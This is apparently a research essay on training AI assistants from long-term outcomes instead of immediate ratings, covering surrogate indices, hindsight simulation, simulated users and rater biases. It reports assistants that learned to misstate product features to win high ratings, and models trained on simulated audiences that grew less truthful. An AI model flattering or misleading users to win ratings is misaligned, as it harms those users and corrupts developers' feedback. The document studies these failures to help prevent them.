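*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how a surrogate index can predict a gain when the real effect is a loss. Suppose people who spend ten extra minutes a day on a site are 5 points more likely to be using it a year later, mainly because they have more free time. An index built from those records would predict a 5-point gain from clickbait that adds ten minutes a day. But clickbait doesn't give anyone more free time, and it may drive some people away. Flattery that brings users back could mislead an assistant's developer in the same way if users who return often in the first week are usually the ones the assistant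 has helped.

Deliberate optimisation adds to the danger. One workshop participant described a team that finds activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60 days, then sends users a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity at 60 days as it used to.

Most of the experts at the workshop nevertheless expected effects to change in size over time but rarely to reverse direction. The best systematic evidence comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 200 randomised tests at Netflix. About 95% of the time, an index based on the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as results measured directly over 63 days.

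That figure makes the index look more accurate than it is, because most of the changes Netflix tested had no clear effect either way, which makes agreement easy. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% also passed after 63 days. It would have approved 65% of all the changes that passed after 63 days, so it missed about a third of the real improvements. It never approved a change that proved clearly harmful. The researchers concluded that Netflix would still gain from shorter tests, since it could run enough extra ones to make up for the missed improvements.

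The Netflix result is only mildly reassuring for an assistant. Its long-term measure covered two months, and Facebook's reversal appeared between one month and two years. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies stop bad experiments early, which leaves few long records of harmful changes. They also list changes to content quality among the cases where reversals are most common, and a change in how an assistant writes is closer to those than to a new page layout. They mainly recommend running at least a few long experiments to check whatever surrogate a company uses.

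### What recommender systems gained by looking further ahead

To recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to, Spotify scored each show by multiplying the predicted chance that a person who saw the recommendation would try it by the predicted number of days, out of the next 60, on which someone who tried it would listen. A show that 10% of people try and then play on three days scores 0.3, so it ranks below a show that 6% try and then play on ten days, which scores 0.6. The system couldn't learn how well a show kept its listeners until 60 days after people had found it, so it gave all new shows the same default value.

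*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) removed most of that wait by learning from each show's listening data as it came in. Its system learned from complete 60-day records of older shows how each day's listening predicts the days that follow. For a new show, the system starts from that general pattern and revises its estimate of the 60-day outcome daily, while tracking how uncertain the estimate is.

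The researchers compared this system with simpler ones in simulations with real listening data. A system that learned only from whether people came back on the second day kept making poor choices. One that waited for the full 60 days did no better until the results began to arrive. Updating daily worked almost as well as an imaginary system that saw all 60 days at once, but only with the general pattern from the older records. When the researchers removed that pattern, daily updating did about as badly as waiting.

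Spotify then ran a randomised test on hundreds of millions of users over two months. Both groups got rankings aimed at 60-day listening, but only one got the daily updates. With daily updates, each recommendation of a recently released show led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60. The gain across all shows was 7%. The updated rankings led slightly fewer people to try a new show, so a developer who counted only immediate discoveries would have kept the old system.

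Spotify credits a recommendation with later listening only if the person clicked on it and started the show from there. If the person found the show by searching instead, the recommendation gets no credit. This rule is easy to apply but can be wrong both ways, since a person who clicked might have found the show anyway and a person who searched might have remembered the recommendation. An assistant's developer could similarly credit a reply only when the user reports acting on it.

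*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system used at YouTube that turns predictions of short-term behaviour into a page of recommendations chosen for long-term satisfaction. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that choosing whom to target by revenue over one to six months didn't detectably beat the existing approach. Targeting by a surrogate index did about as well as targeting by actual 18-month revenue, though the experts at the workshop point out that this comparison had little statistical power.

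These methods work partly because the same item goes to many people. Thousands of listeners can try one podcast, so evidence about it builds up quickly. An assistant may write a particular CV only once, so its developer would have to group similar replies, for example by whether the assistant asked about the job before rewriting the CV, or compare whole versions of the model. Recommender companies also already have the listening records, while an assistant's developer has to learn from users whether they got interviews.

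### How many users it takes

Even a good outcome measure needs enough users to separate a real difference from luck. Suppose 70% of users succeed with the advice of one version of an assistant and 60% with another's. The standard formula for the number of users needed with each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 70% and 60%, n is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 users per version.

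The number of users needed to compare versions grows quickly as the versions become more alike, and many users won't report back. About 95% of participants returned in the British trial of personal advice, but they had been recruited for a study. In the cooking and repair study, only 16.7% gave a rating, even though the assistant asked immediately.

| Success rates compared | Outcomes needed per version | Users to ask if 95% answer | Users to ask if 16.7% answer |
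|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 350 | 370 | 2,100 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,370 | 1,450 | 8,200 |
| 70% and 68% | 8,390 | 8,830 | 50,000 |

A developer with millions of users can reach even the largest of these numbers, but asking more people doesn't remove the bias that arises when those who reply differ from those who don't. Users who ignore the advice also increase the number needed. If a quarter of users ignore it and half of them succeed anyway, the overall success rates become 65% and 57.5%, and detecting that difference takes about 660 users per version instead of 350.

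These numbers apply to a comparison between two versions, and a developer would need far more to measure every response separately. Training can work with less certainty about each response. Suppose a developer gives the better reply to one randomly chosen user and the worse reply to another, then labels a reply as preferred if it succeeds and the other fails. The better reply alone succeeds in 28% of such pairs (0.7 × 0.4), the worse one alone succeeds in 18% (0.3 × 0.6), and the remaining 54% are ties. The better reply wins 61% of the pairs that aren't ties.

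Outcome labels are very noisy, but their errors don't favour any particular style of writing, so they largely cancel out over enough pairs. Immediate ratings can be much more consistent but still systematically favour fluent mistakes. Cursor's experience suggests that noisy labels require a lot of data. The company says it needs large batches to see progress, even with feedback that arrives within the hour. The advantage of outcome labels also depends on each outcome being recorded accurately. When users judge the outcome themselves, luck and knowledge of the result can distort their ratings.

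### Has anyone trained an assistant this way?

No developer has publicly documented an assistant trained on what happened to its users weeks or months after they acted on its advice. Companies may be training assistants this way privately, and two have described a similar approach.

Intercom's customer-service assistant, Fin, handles about two million queries a week. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained its own model for Fin with reinforcement learning based on whether real customers' problems were resolved. Intercom says in *Announcing Fin Apex* that the model resolves more issues than any other available. A resolved query is a real outcome, but a support desk normally learns about it during the conversation or soon after. Who decides whether a problem is resolved also matters. In Kongsilp's simulated airline and shop conversations, customers often seemed satisfied when the assistant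 hadn't done what they asked.

Slingshot AI makes Ash, an assistant for people seeking therapy. Its press release on Business Wire says that Ash improves from "both immediate and longer-term signals". Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology* describes a reward that combines signals from users with a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. The comparisons are meant to favour long-term benefit, but the experts are still predicting that benefit, because they compare replies before the outcome is known.

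The closest published experiment, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to estimate the probability that political, economic and business events would happen within days or weeks. To avoid waiting for outcomes, it used 5,120 questions about events whose outcomes were already known but came after the model's knowledge cutoff. For each question, the model saw only news published before the forecast date, and a second model used later news to determine what had happened.

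The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. A forecast of 90% earned −0.11 if the event happened and −2.30 if it didn't, so the penalty was large when the model was confidently wrong. The model made four forecasts for every question, and training favoured those that scored above their average, so the difficulty of the question didn't affect the comparison.

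The researchers tested the model on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and result. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. A related model about seven times as large scored 0.211 without the training.

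So a language model can learn from events that took weeks to unfold, at least when someone has already recorded the results. But forecasts are much easier to learn from than advice, because a forecast doesn't affect the event, and one result is enough to score every forecast of it. With CV advice, for example, a job-seeker sends an employer one version, and the reply is some evidence about that version, but nobody learns how the employer would have responded to the others.

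## Showing raters simulated consequences before they rate

In hindsight simulation, a language model generates a plausible outcome of following a response, and the rater sees that outcome before giving a score. For example, a model can generate an employer's plausible reply to each of several versions of a CV in seconds, whereas a job-seeker would send only one version. The developer doesn't have to wait months for real outcomes, chase users for replies or expose anyone to harm.

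Liang and colleagues, who created the mock shop with the televisions, turned this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They argue that the simulated outcomes can be inaccurate, and can even come from the assistant's own model, without giving the assistant an incentive to mislead anyone.

### Foresight and hindsight values in symbols

Suppose a conversation ends at step k and the user then acts for N more steps. At each step t the world is in some state s_t, the user takes an action a_t, and r(s_t, a_t) measures how good the result is for the user. The user's utility is the discounted total:

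U = sum of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t), for t from k to k + N

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less.

The conversation leaves the user in a state of mind, z, which includes whatever the assistant has led them to believe. Let EU(s, z) be the average utility of a user who starts from world state s and acts on z. The two values differ only in where s comes from:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

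hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is the user's belief about the world after the conversation, and P(s | w) is the simulator's probability distribution over states of the world, given its own information w. In both formulas z influences what the user does, as it should, since advice works by changing what people do. In the foresight value, z also influences what the user expects to happen, so an assistant can raise that value just by making the user more optimistic.

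The hindsight value removes that opportunity only if w does not depend on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that the simulator receives the user's choice of television but not the assistant's claims about it.

In one purchase from their experiments, a simulated shopper wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The table shows the difference by applying the mock shop's scoring rule to that purchase.

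| Choice | Price | 8K resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Buy nothing | – | – | 0 |

Option B counts as a failure because nothing in the shop's records shows that it has 8K resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended it as the cheapest 8K set, and the shopper bought it. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes recommended Option C.

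Now suppose each shopper leaves the chat 90% sure that the recommended set is the cheapest with 8K. Both conversations have a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so a rater who goes by expectations has no reason to prefer either, even though the hindsight values are −1 and 1.

### How far ahead a rater has to see

A simulation has to stop somewhere, while real consequences continue. Liang and colleagues calculate how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps. If the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, the difference in utility between two courses of events, judged after N steps, is wrong by at most

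γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The steps a rater doesn't see can change the total discounted reward by at most the sum of the largest possible discounted differences at each of those steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward range of 1, this bound is 9 for a rater who sees no later steps, 1.09 for one who sees 20 and 0.05 for one who sees 50. For comparison, two complete futures can differ by at most 10.

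The theorem applies this to preferences by assuming that the rater's choices follow the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. If one future is better than another by 1, the rater should prefer it 73% of the time. If the rater sees 20 steps, the rate could be anywhere from 48% to 89%, but with 50 steps it must be between 72% and 74%.

The bound covers only the part of the future that the rater doesn't see. It assumes the simulator shows the rest accurately, so it doesn't support the claim that an inaccurate simulator is good enough. That claim rests on the separate argument about w.

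The bound also depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.99, a rater who sees 50 steps can still be wrong by about 60 out of a possible 100, and needs to see more than 750 steps to bring the bound down to 0.05. Nobody could read that many before rating a piece of career advice. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments because, in a shop, one step is enough to show whether the item meets the requirement.

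### Training with simulated shoppers

The experiments covered three kinds of advice: what to buy in an online shop, where to eat and which online course to take. Each had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops for the shop, or Italian and Japanese food for the restaurants. For every conversation, a program chose a category and made up three options, each with a price and eight features. Each feature could be favourable, unfavourable or unspecified, which allowed 6,561 combinations per category. The assistant could see a full table of the options, but the customer had to ask the assistant about them.

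Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, played the customer and also simulated the outcomes. The assistants in training were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers collected preference pairs as follows:

1. The simulated customer received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talked to the assistants of two different shops.
2. In each shop, it bought one of the three options or left without buying.
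3. The simulator showed it the outcome.
4. The customer chose the shop whose service it found more satisfactory.

For the comparison models, the researchers left out step 3. They gathered 11,000 pairs per task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for checking progress, and tested the resulting models on 1,200 new cases.

The customer saw the outcome with either partial or oracle hindsight. Partial hindsight gave it only limited information, such as whether the item it had bought met the requirement, while oracle hindsight gave it the full set of information. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, where buyers learn about the television they took home but rarely about the ones they left in the shop.

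The researchers then used the pairs for ordinary training, with both direct preference optimisation and a reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the simulated rater knew | Average rating | Average utility |
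|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct preference optimisation | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Partial hindsight from the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average rating of 0.97 means nearly every customer gave five out of five. An average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable, since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero. Ratings rose steadily while utility fell during training on immediate feedback, but both rose during training with simulated outcomes.

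With immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than direct preference optimisation. This fits the idea that stronger optimisation exploits more of the raters' errors, but comparing two algorithms on one small model can't establish it. Liang and colleagues report the same pattern for restaurants and courses with Llama-3-8B, in that immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

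When the assistant's own model served as the simulator, the assistant ended with a utility of 0.12 instead of 0.18, a gap small enough that it could be noise. The researchers read this as support for their claim that the simulator can be weak, but whether it does support the claim depends on what the simulator had to know.

### People in the mock shop

Real shoppers also fared better with the assistant trained with simulated outcomes. In the 200-person study, its ratings held up after buyers learned the outcome (3.71, against 2.65 for the other assistant). Its users' average utility was 0.43, against −0.16. Their regret rate, based on whether they kept or returned the item, was 0.23, against 0.64.

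People's immediate ratings of the assistant trained with simulated outcomes were correlated with how well their purchases turned out, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant. Training with hindsight may also make immediate ratings collected afterward more trustworthy, presumably because customers who get honest answers have a better idea of what they are buying.

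The tightly controlled study used ten shopping scenarios, and each participant saw only one. Participants chose among three actions, such as asking about the price, and read replies that the researchers had generated beforehand. The typical participant finished in under five minutes, and no one spent their own money.

Models supplied all the preference pairs used in training, so no person rated a simulated outcome for that purpose. People tested only the finished assistants. To check that the simulated customers resembled real ones, the researchers gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The majority's preferred shop matched the model's choice in all ten, and the purchases matched 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 70%.

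### Truthfulness outside the shop

Liang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B general tests of truthfulness and privacy after training it only on shopping conversations.

| Test (higher is better) | Before shop training | After immediate feedback | After simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, avoiding invented facts, average of four tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
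| HaluEval, spotting invented facts in answers | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, spotting invented facts in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

On HaluEval, the model decides whether a text contains an invented fact, and random guessing scores 0.50. Training on immediate feedback in a shop setting removed most of the model's modest ability at this unrelated task, while training on simulated outcomes preserved the ability but hardly improved it. The gains on TrustLLM are larger, though its sycophancy score, where lower is better, only fell from 0.685 to 0.667.

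In their published abstract, Liang and colleagues describe these results as strong generalisation. A more cautious summary of the HaluEval results would be that the method avoided a harmful side effect. The tables also show no margins of error. Even so, rewarding false claims about televisions made a model worse at judging facts elsewhere.

### What the simulator had to know

A program generated every television in the shop, so no model could have learned from its training whether Option B had 8K resolution. The simulator had to use the hidden table to report the outcome of a purchase correctly, which made its task closer to looking up a fact than to predicting the future. This explains why a 7-billion-parameter model could do it nearly as well as one ten times the size.

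The improvement may therefore come more from the table than from the simulation. A developer with a reliable table of facts could show it to the rater directly, or have a program check each claim against it, and get a verifiable reward like those already common for code. No raters in the experiments saw the table without a simulated purchase, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. Showing an outcome has a clear advantage over checking claims, because the rating then depends on how the reply affects the purchase. A true statement would pass a fact-check even if it led the shopper to buy the wrong television.

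What the outcome leaves out matters too, as a failure with a dishwasher shows. The customer wanted adjustable racks at the lowest price. Option A had them for $950, Option B had them for $770, and the listing for Option C, at $584, didn't say. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only Option A qualified. The customer bought it, and the purchase scored 770 / 950 = 0.81. Under partial hindsight, such a customer learns that the racks are adjustable and has no reason to complain, so training does little to discourage the assistant from keeping quiet about Option B. (The assistant trained on immediate feedback did worse, claiming that Option C had adjustable racks, and its customer bought that one.)

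Showing raters the full set of information would expose the omission, but a developer can do that only where someone has already listed the alternatives. Listing them is easy for three dishwashers and much harder for the careers open to a 40-year-old teacher.

### Advice with open-ended outcomes

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simple query may not be enough to simulate a multi-stage process, and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold. They also note that people value the same outcome differently, depending on their aims and tolerance for risk. Bansal and colleagues could show 90 days of consequences at their wholesaler because a program with fixed rules produced them, but no such program exists for a marriage or a change of career.

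Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a difficult case in which a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant replies each time that the person is probably just busy. Any one of these answers may be fine, but over several weeks they can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. A simulator would have to generate weeks of messages, the other person's behaviour and the user's changing mood. Someone would also have to decide whether it should report what happened to the relationship, the user's peace of mind or how clearly the user came to see things.

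Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of longer-term signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores individual replies on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. The second trains a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its early part. The third compares whole conversations by how they ended, for example with less regret. The prediction model resembles hindsight simulation, but it would learn from recorded outcomes, so a developer would still have to collect some.

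Open-ended advice also makes it harder to keep the assistant's words away from the simulator. In the shop, the simulator needs only a single letter showing which item the customer bought. To simulate someone following a career plan, it has to read the plan. If the assistant writes that the person will have a job within three months of finishing a course, the simulator may repeat that as an outcome. The assistant could then raise its score by writing more optimistic plans, which is the incentive the method is meant to remove. Another model could first reduce each plan to a list of actions, but some optimism might remain, and the experiments with shops, restaurants and courses didn't need this step.

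### When simulator and assistant share a mistake

A flawed simulator can do harm, because an assistant can gain by recommending whatever the simulator overrates. The argument that it does no harm is right about persuasion, because an assistant gains nothing by making the user more hopeful if the simulator never reads the conversation.

Suppose users ask how to sleep better, and the assistant can suggest a supplement or a regular bedtime. In reality, the supplement helps 40% of people and the regular bedtime helps 60%. But the assistant and the simulator were both trained on a lot of advertising, and the supplement helps 80% of simulated users. A rater compares one simulated user who took the supplement with one who kept a regular bedtime, and prefers the advice that worked.

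| | Supplement works, bedtime fails | Bedtime works, supplement fails | Supplement's share of decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 31% |
| Simulated outcomes | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | 73% |

The simulator's mistake doesn't depend on anything the assistant wrote, so the condition on w holds, but training still favours the worse advice. Generating a thousand outcomes instead of one would make the labels more consistent but would not change the bias.

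The experiment that used the assistant's own model as simulator didn't test this danger, which arises when both models have learned the same falsehood and no table contradicts it. A small model may misread a table, but its errors are unlikely to favour the same television every time, and its input included the correct answer. Turtel and colleagues, who trained a forecasting model on real events, argue more generally that a model judge reviewing the same information as the first model can pass on its own biases, whereas a real outcome adds information that neither model had.

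Using a simulator from a different company might help where the two models' errors differ, though most large models learn from similar text. A better safeguard is to test the simulator on past cases with known results before using it for training. It may well score poorly. Before Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting model on real outcomes, it did hardly better than always answering 50%. Predicting how a sleep routine will work for one person isn't obviously easier than forecasting an election, and far fewer records exist to learn from.

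The paper on hindsight simulation appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. No independent team seems to have published a replication, and no developer has reported using the method on a large commercial assistant. The largest assistant in the experiments had 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might make fewer false claims about televisions, which would leave less for hindsight to correct, but it might also be more persuasive, which would leave more to correct.

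### Asking raters to imagine the months ahead

Asking raters to imagine the consequences themselves costs much less. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 161 people who give advice at work, such as teachers, personal trainers and human-resources staff, judged replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post came with four unlabeled replies, two of them popular human comments and the other two from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters ranked the replies from best to worst overall, then ranked them again after the instruction "Imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next few months".

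The second ranking widened the models' lead over the human comments. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had been about level overall, but GPT-4o now came out ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up with 49 raters and edited versions of the replies, a human comment polished by a model ranked best overall, and a GPT-4o reply polished in the same way ranked best for long-term benefit.

The study did compare rankings made with and without the instruction, but the same people made both, one straight after the other. After ranking four replies, someone who gets a new question may change the order because the researchers seem to expect it. A separate group that saw only one of the questions would have ruled this out. Nobody followed up the people who wrote the posts, so there is no way to know which ranking was closer to the truth.

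Asking raters to imagine having a particular goal had a modest effect in one experiment. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, trained models to be less ready to settle personal questions on the user's behalf, and asked 198 people to compare the new replies with the old ones. Half chose the reply they preferred, and they picked the new one 46% of the time. The others were told to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation, and they picked the new one 53% of the time. The new replies got barely more than half of the choices even though that instruction came close to describing what they were designed to do. The instruction also gave raters only a goal and did not describe any consequences.

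A different pair of questions produced a gap of similar size. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, trained a small model to choose between comforting, challenging and practical advice to suit the situation. They asked 159 experienced advice-givers to rank replies from this and other models twice, once by what the person would want now and once by what would help them make progress, even if less comforting. The trained model beat the original 49.5% of the time on the first question and 56.3% on the second. The raters also thought its replies slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the AI models used as judges had predicted less harm.

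In an earlier test with 178 raters, the same team tried models that imitated human replies from Reddit, which were often cynical or indulgent. The raters rated these models below the starting model on both questions, by almost the same margin. The choice of question seems to matter mainly when the replies are close in quality.

All of these raters were still judging by foresight value, because they imagined the coming months based on their own beliefs, which the reply had helped to form. If the television shopper imagines the next few months, they still imagine a television with 8K resolution. Telling raters to think ahead can make them give more weight to effort, motivation or the need to hear something unwelcome, which is useful for advice on self-discipline, but it cannot give them a fact they are missing.

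### Simulated users who reply over several turns

Simulated raters who aren't shown simulated consequences are no better protected against persuasion than real raters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities. The audience chose between two versions, and the researchers trained each model on the majority's choice. Nobody in the audience learned what the product was like or whether the news in the post was true.

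After one form of this training, simulated customers preferred Llama's new pitches to its old ones about 56% of the time. Real people did too, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more pitch in 300, although the model was instructed to stay truthful. The largest change was in social media posts by the other model, Qwen, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, but it fell in Llama's posts. On average the training made the models less truthful, but the effect varied a good deal between models and tasks.

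A simulated user has more to react to if it continues the conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a user's next message and a private record of what the user thought of the last answer, including a score from 1 to 5. They used about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, and the model Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the private reactions from what users wrote next. In their example, a user who wants help with a browser extension writes only "try something different", while the private record has a score of 2 out of 5 because the answer misunderstood the user's setup. The method could recover some of the dissatisfaction that polite or terse users leave out of their messages.

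The private scores agree moderately with real ones. On 909 conversations that people had rated, the rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size. For models of the same size that had only been asked to play a user, it was 0.24 to 0.34.

Naous and colleagues then trained a very small assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, in conversations with a simulated user, rewarding it with the average private score over all the turns. Training raised the share of checklist requirements its answers met from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with the simplest alternative, an untrained simulator and a separate model as judge, raised it to 39.8%, so most of the gain came from training in conversation with any simulated user. The private scores had a clearer benefit in computing, cutting the amount needed for training by more than half.

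The assistant does not learn from any of this whether its advice would work. Naous and colleagues deliberately limited the simulated user's thoughts to what a real user could observe, such as whether the answer followed all the instructions. This makes the simulation more realistic, but it also means that a simulated shopper, like a real one, will thank the assistant for recommending the wrong television.

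Conversations between models also don't show how the trained assistant would affect real people. *MIMESIS* (2026), which presents another way to train simulated users, includes a test with a panel of nine of them. The paper acknowledges that simulators from different model families may share the same biases, that transfer to human users is untested, and that its measurements don't cover users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

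A simulated user becomes much more informative when its actions have results. In the shop experiments, the simulated customer bought something and then found out what it was. For code, a developer could let the simulated user run the program on a copy of the data, so that the command that deletes every account would produce an empty table before anyone rated the answer. The outcome would be real even though the user was simulated. Most personal advice can't be tested this way, so the rating can be no better than the simulator's knowledge of how such advice usually turns out.

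## How ratings made after the outcome can mislead

A rater who learns what happened, in life or in a simulation, has facts that an immediate rater lacks. The shopper whose television turns out not to have 8K resolution is right to lower the score, because the assistant could see the specifications and misreported them. But a lot of advice can only improve a user's chances, so a rater who sees the result may blame the assistant for bad luck or praise it for good luck. An assistant rewarded for results may also learn to get better reports from users without improving their lives.

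### Blame for bad luck

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result reveals nothing new about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician chose to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70.

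The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Hindsight simulation with full information also shows raters how the rejected options would have turned out, so those results can sway their ratings too.

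Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey had asked said outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias. Most people in the later study thought outcomes should count. The 44 who said outcomes definitely or probably shouldn't count still gave higher ratings after success (1.71 against 0.96). Telling raters to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to work well. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

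Some of this shift would be reasonable when users rate an assistant. Baron and Hershey told their raters the odds, but users rarely know them. If a user doesn't know how often an operation or a job application fails, a failure is some evidence that the odds were worse than the advice implied.

### Results that seem obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Students who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. False endings had a similar effect. Students who had read that the war ended in stalemate with no peace settlement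 put the chance of that at 48.0%, while those who had read no ending put it at 32.3%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and in every one the reported ending seemed more likely to students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He then asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they overestimated what they would have known.

Later evidence is more mixed for hindsight bias than for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online replication atlas, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated Fischhoff's follow-up with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, failed to replicate the original experiment and concluded that it had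 low replicability. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which varied with how familiar people were with the task. The bias probably exists, but a developer shouldn't assume that it is as large as in Fischhoff's war experiment.

Even a moderate hindsight bias would distort ratings of warnings. Fischhoff's students gave an outcome roughly twice the odds when told it had happened. Suppose an assistant correctly tells travellers that they have a 10% chance of missing a connection. If hindsight doubled the odds, the risk would seem like about 18% to travellers who missed it, so the accurate warning would look too mild. Travellers who caught their connection might think the warning overcautious. A developer can avoid the problem by recording the stated probability in advance and comparing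 it with how often the event happens, as Turtel and colleagues did when training a forecasting model.

### Good advice that fails

Two tenants ask an assistant how to get a deposit back. It tells Ann to photograph the flat, collect her receipts and write a dated letter citing the tenancy agreement. It tells Ben to send an angry email threatening to sue, and doesn't mention evidence. Ann's landlord is bankrupt, and she gets nothing. Ben's landlord is selling the flat that week and pays to avoid trouble. A month later, Ben gives the assistant five out of five and Ann gives it two. A developer who turned these ratings into a preference pair would teach the assistant to recommend angry emails.

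Suppose the careful approach recovers the deposit for 80% of tenants and the careless one for 60%. In 12% of pairs (0.2 × 0.6), the tenant given careful advice fails to recover the deposit and the other succeeds, as with Ann and Ben. In another 56%, both succeed or both fail. The outcomes therefore favour the careful advice in only 32% of pairs, but the difference in success rates soon becomes clear in larger groups.

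| Tenants who try each approach | Chance that the careless approach does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 50 | about 2% |
| 100 | about 0.1% |

Averaging also makes outcome bias much less harmful. If raters always gave 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, as the averages in the replication suggest, the careful advice would average 1.56 and the careless advice 1.34. Each rating would still reflect luck, but the averages would rank the two approaches by how often they work. Baron and Hershey similarly say that outcomes can teach people about probabilities only over a series of similar decisions. Without random assignment, the comparison can fail because the cases differ, for instance if the assistant recommends formal letters mostly to tenants with difficult landlords.

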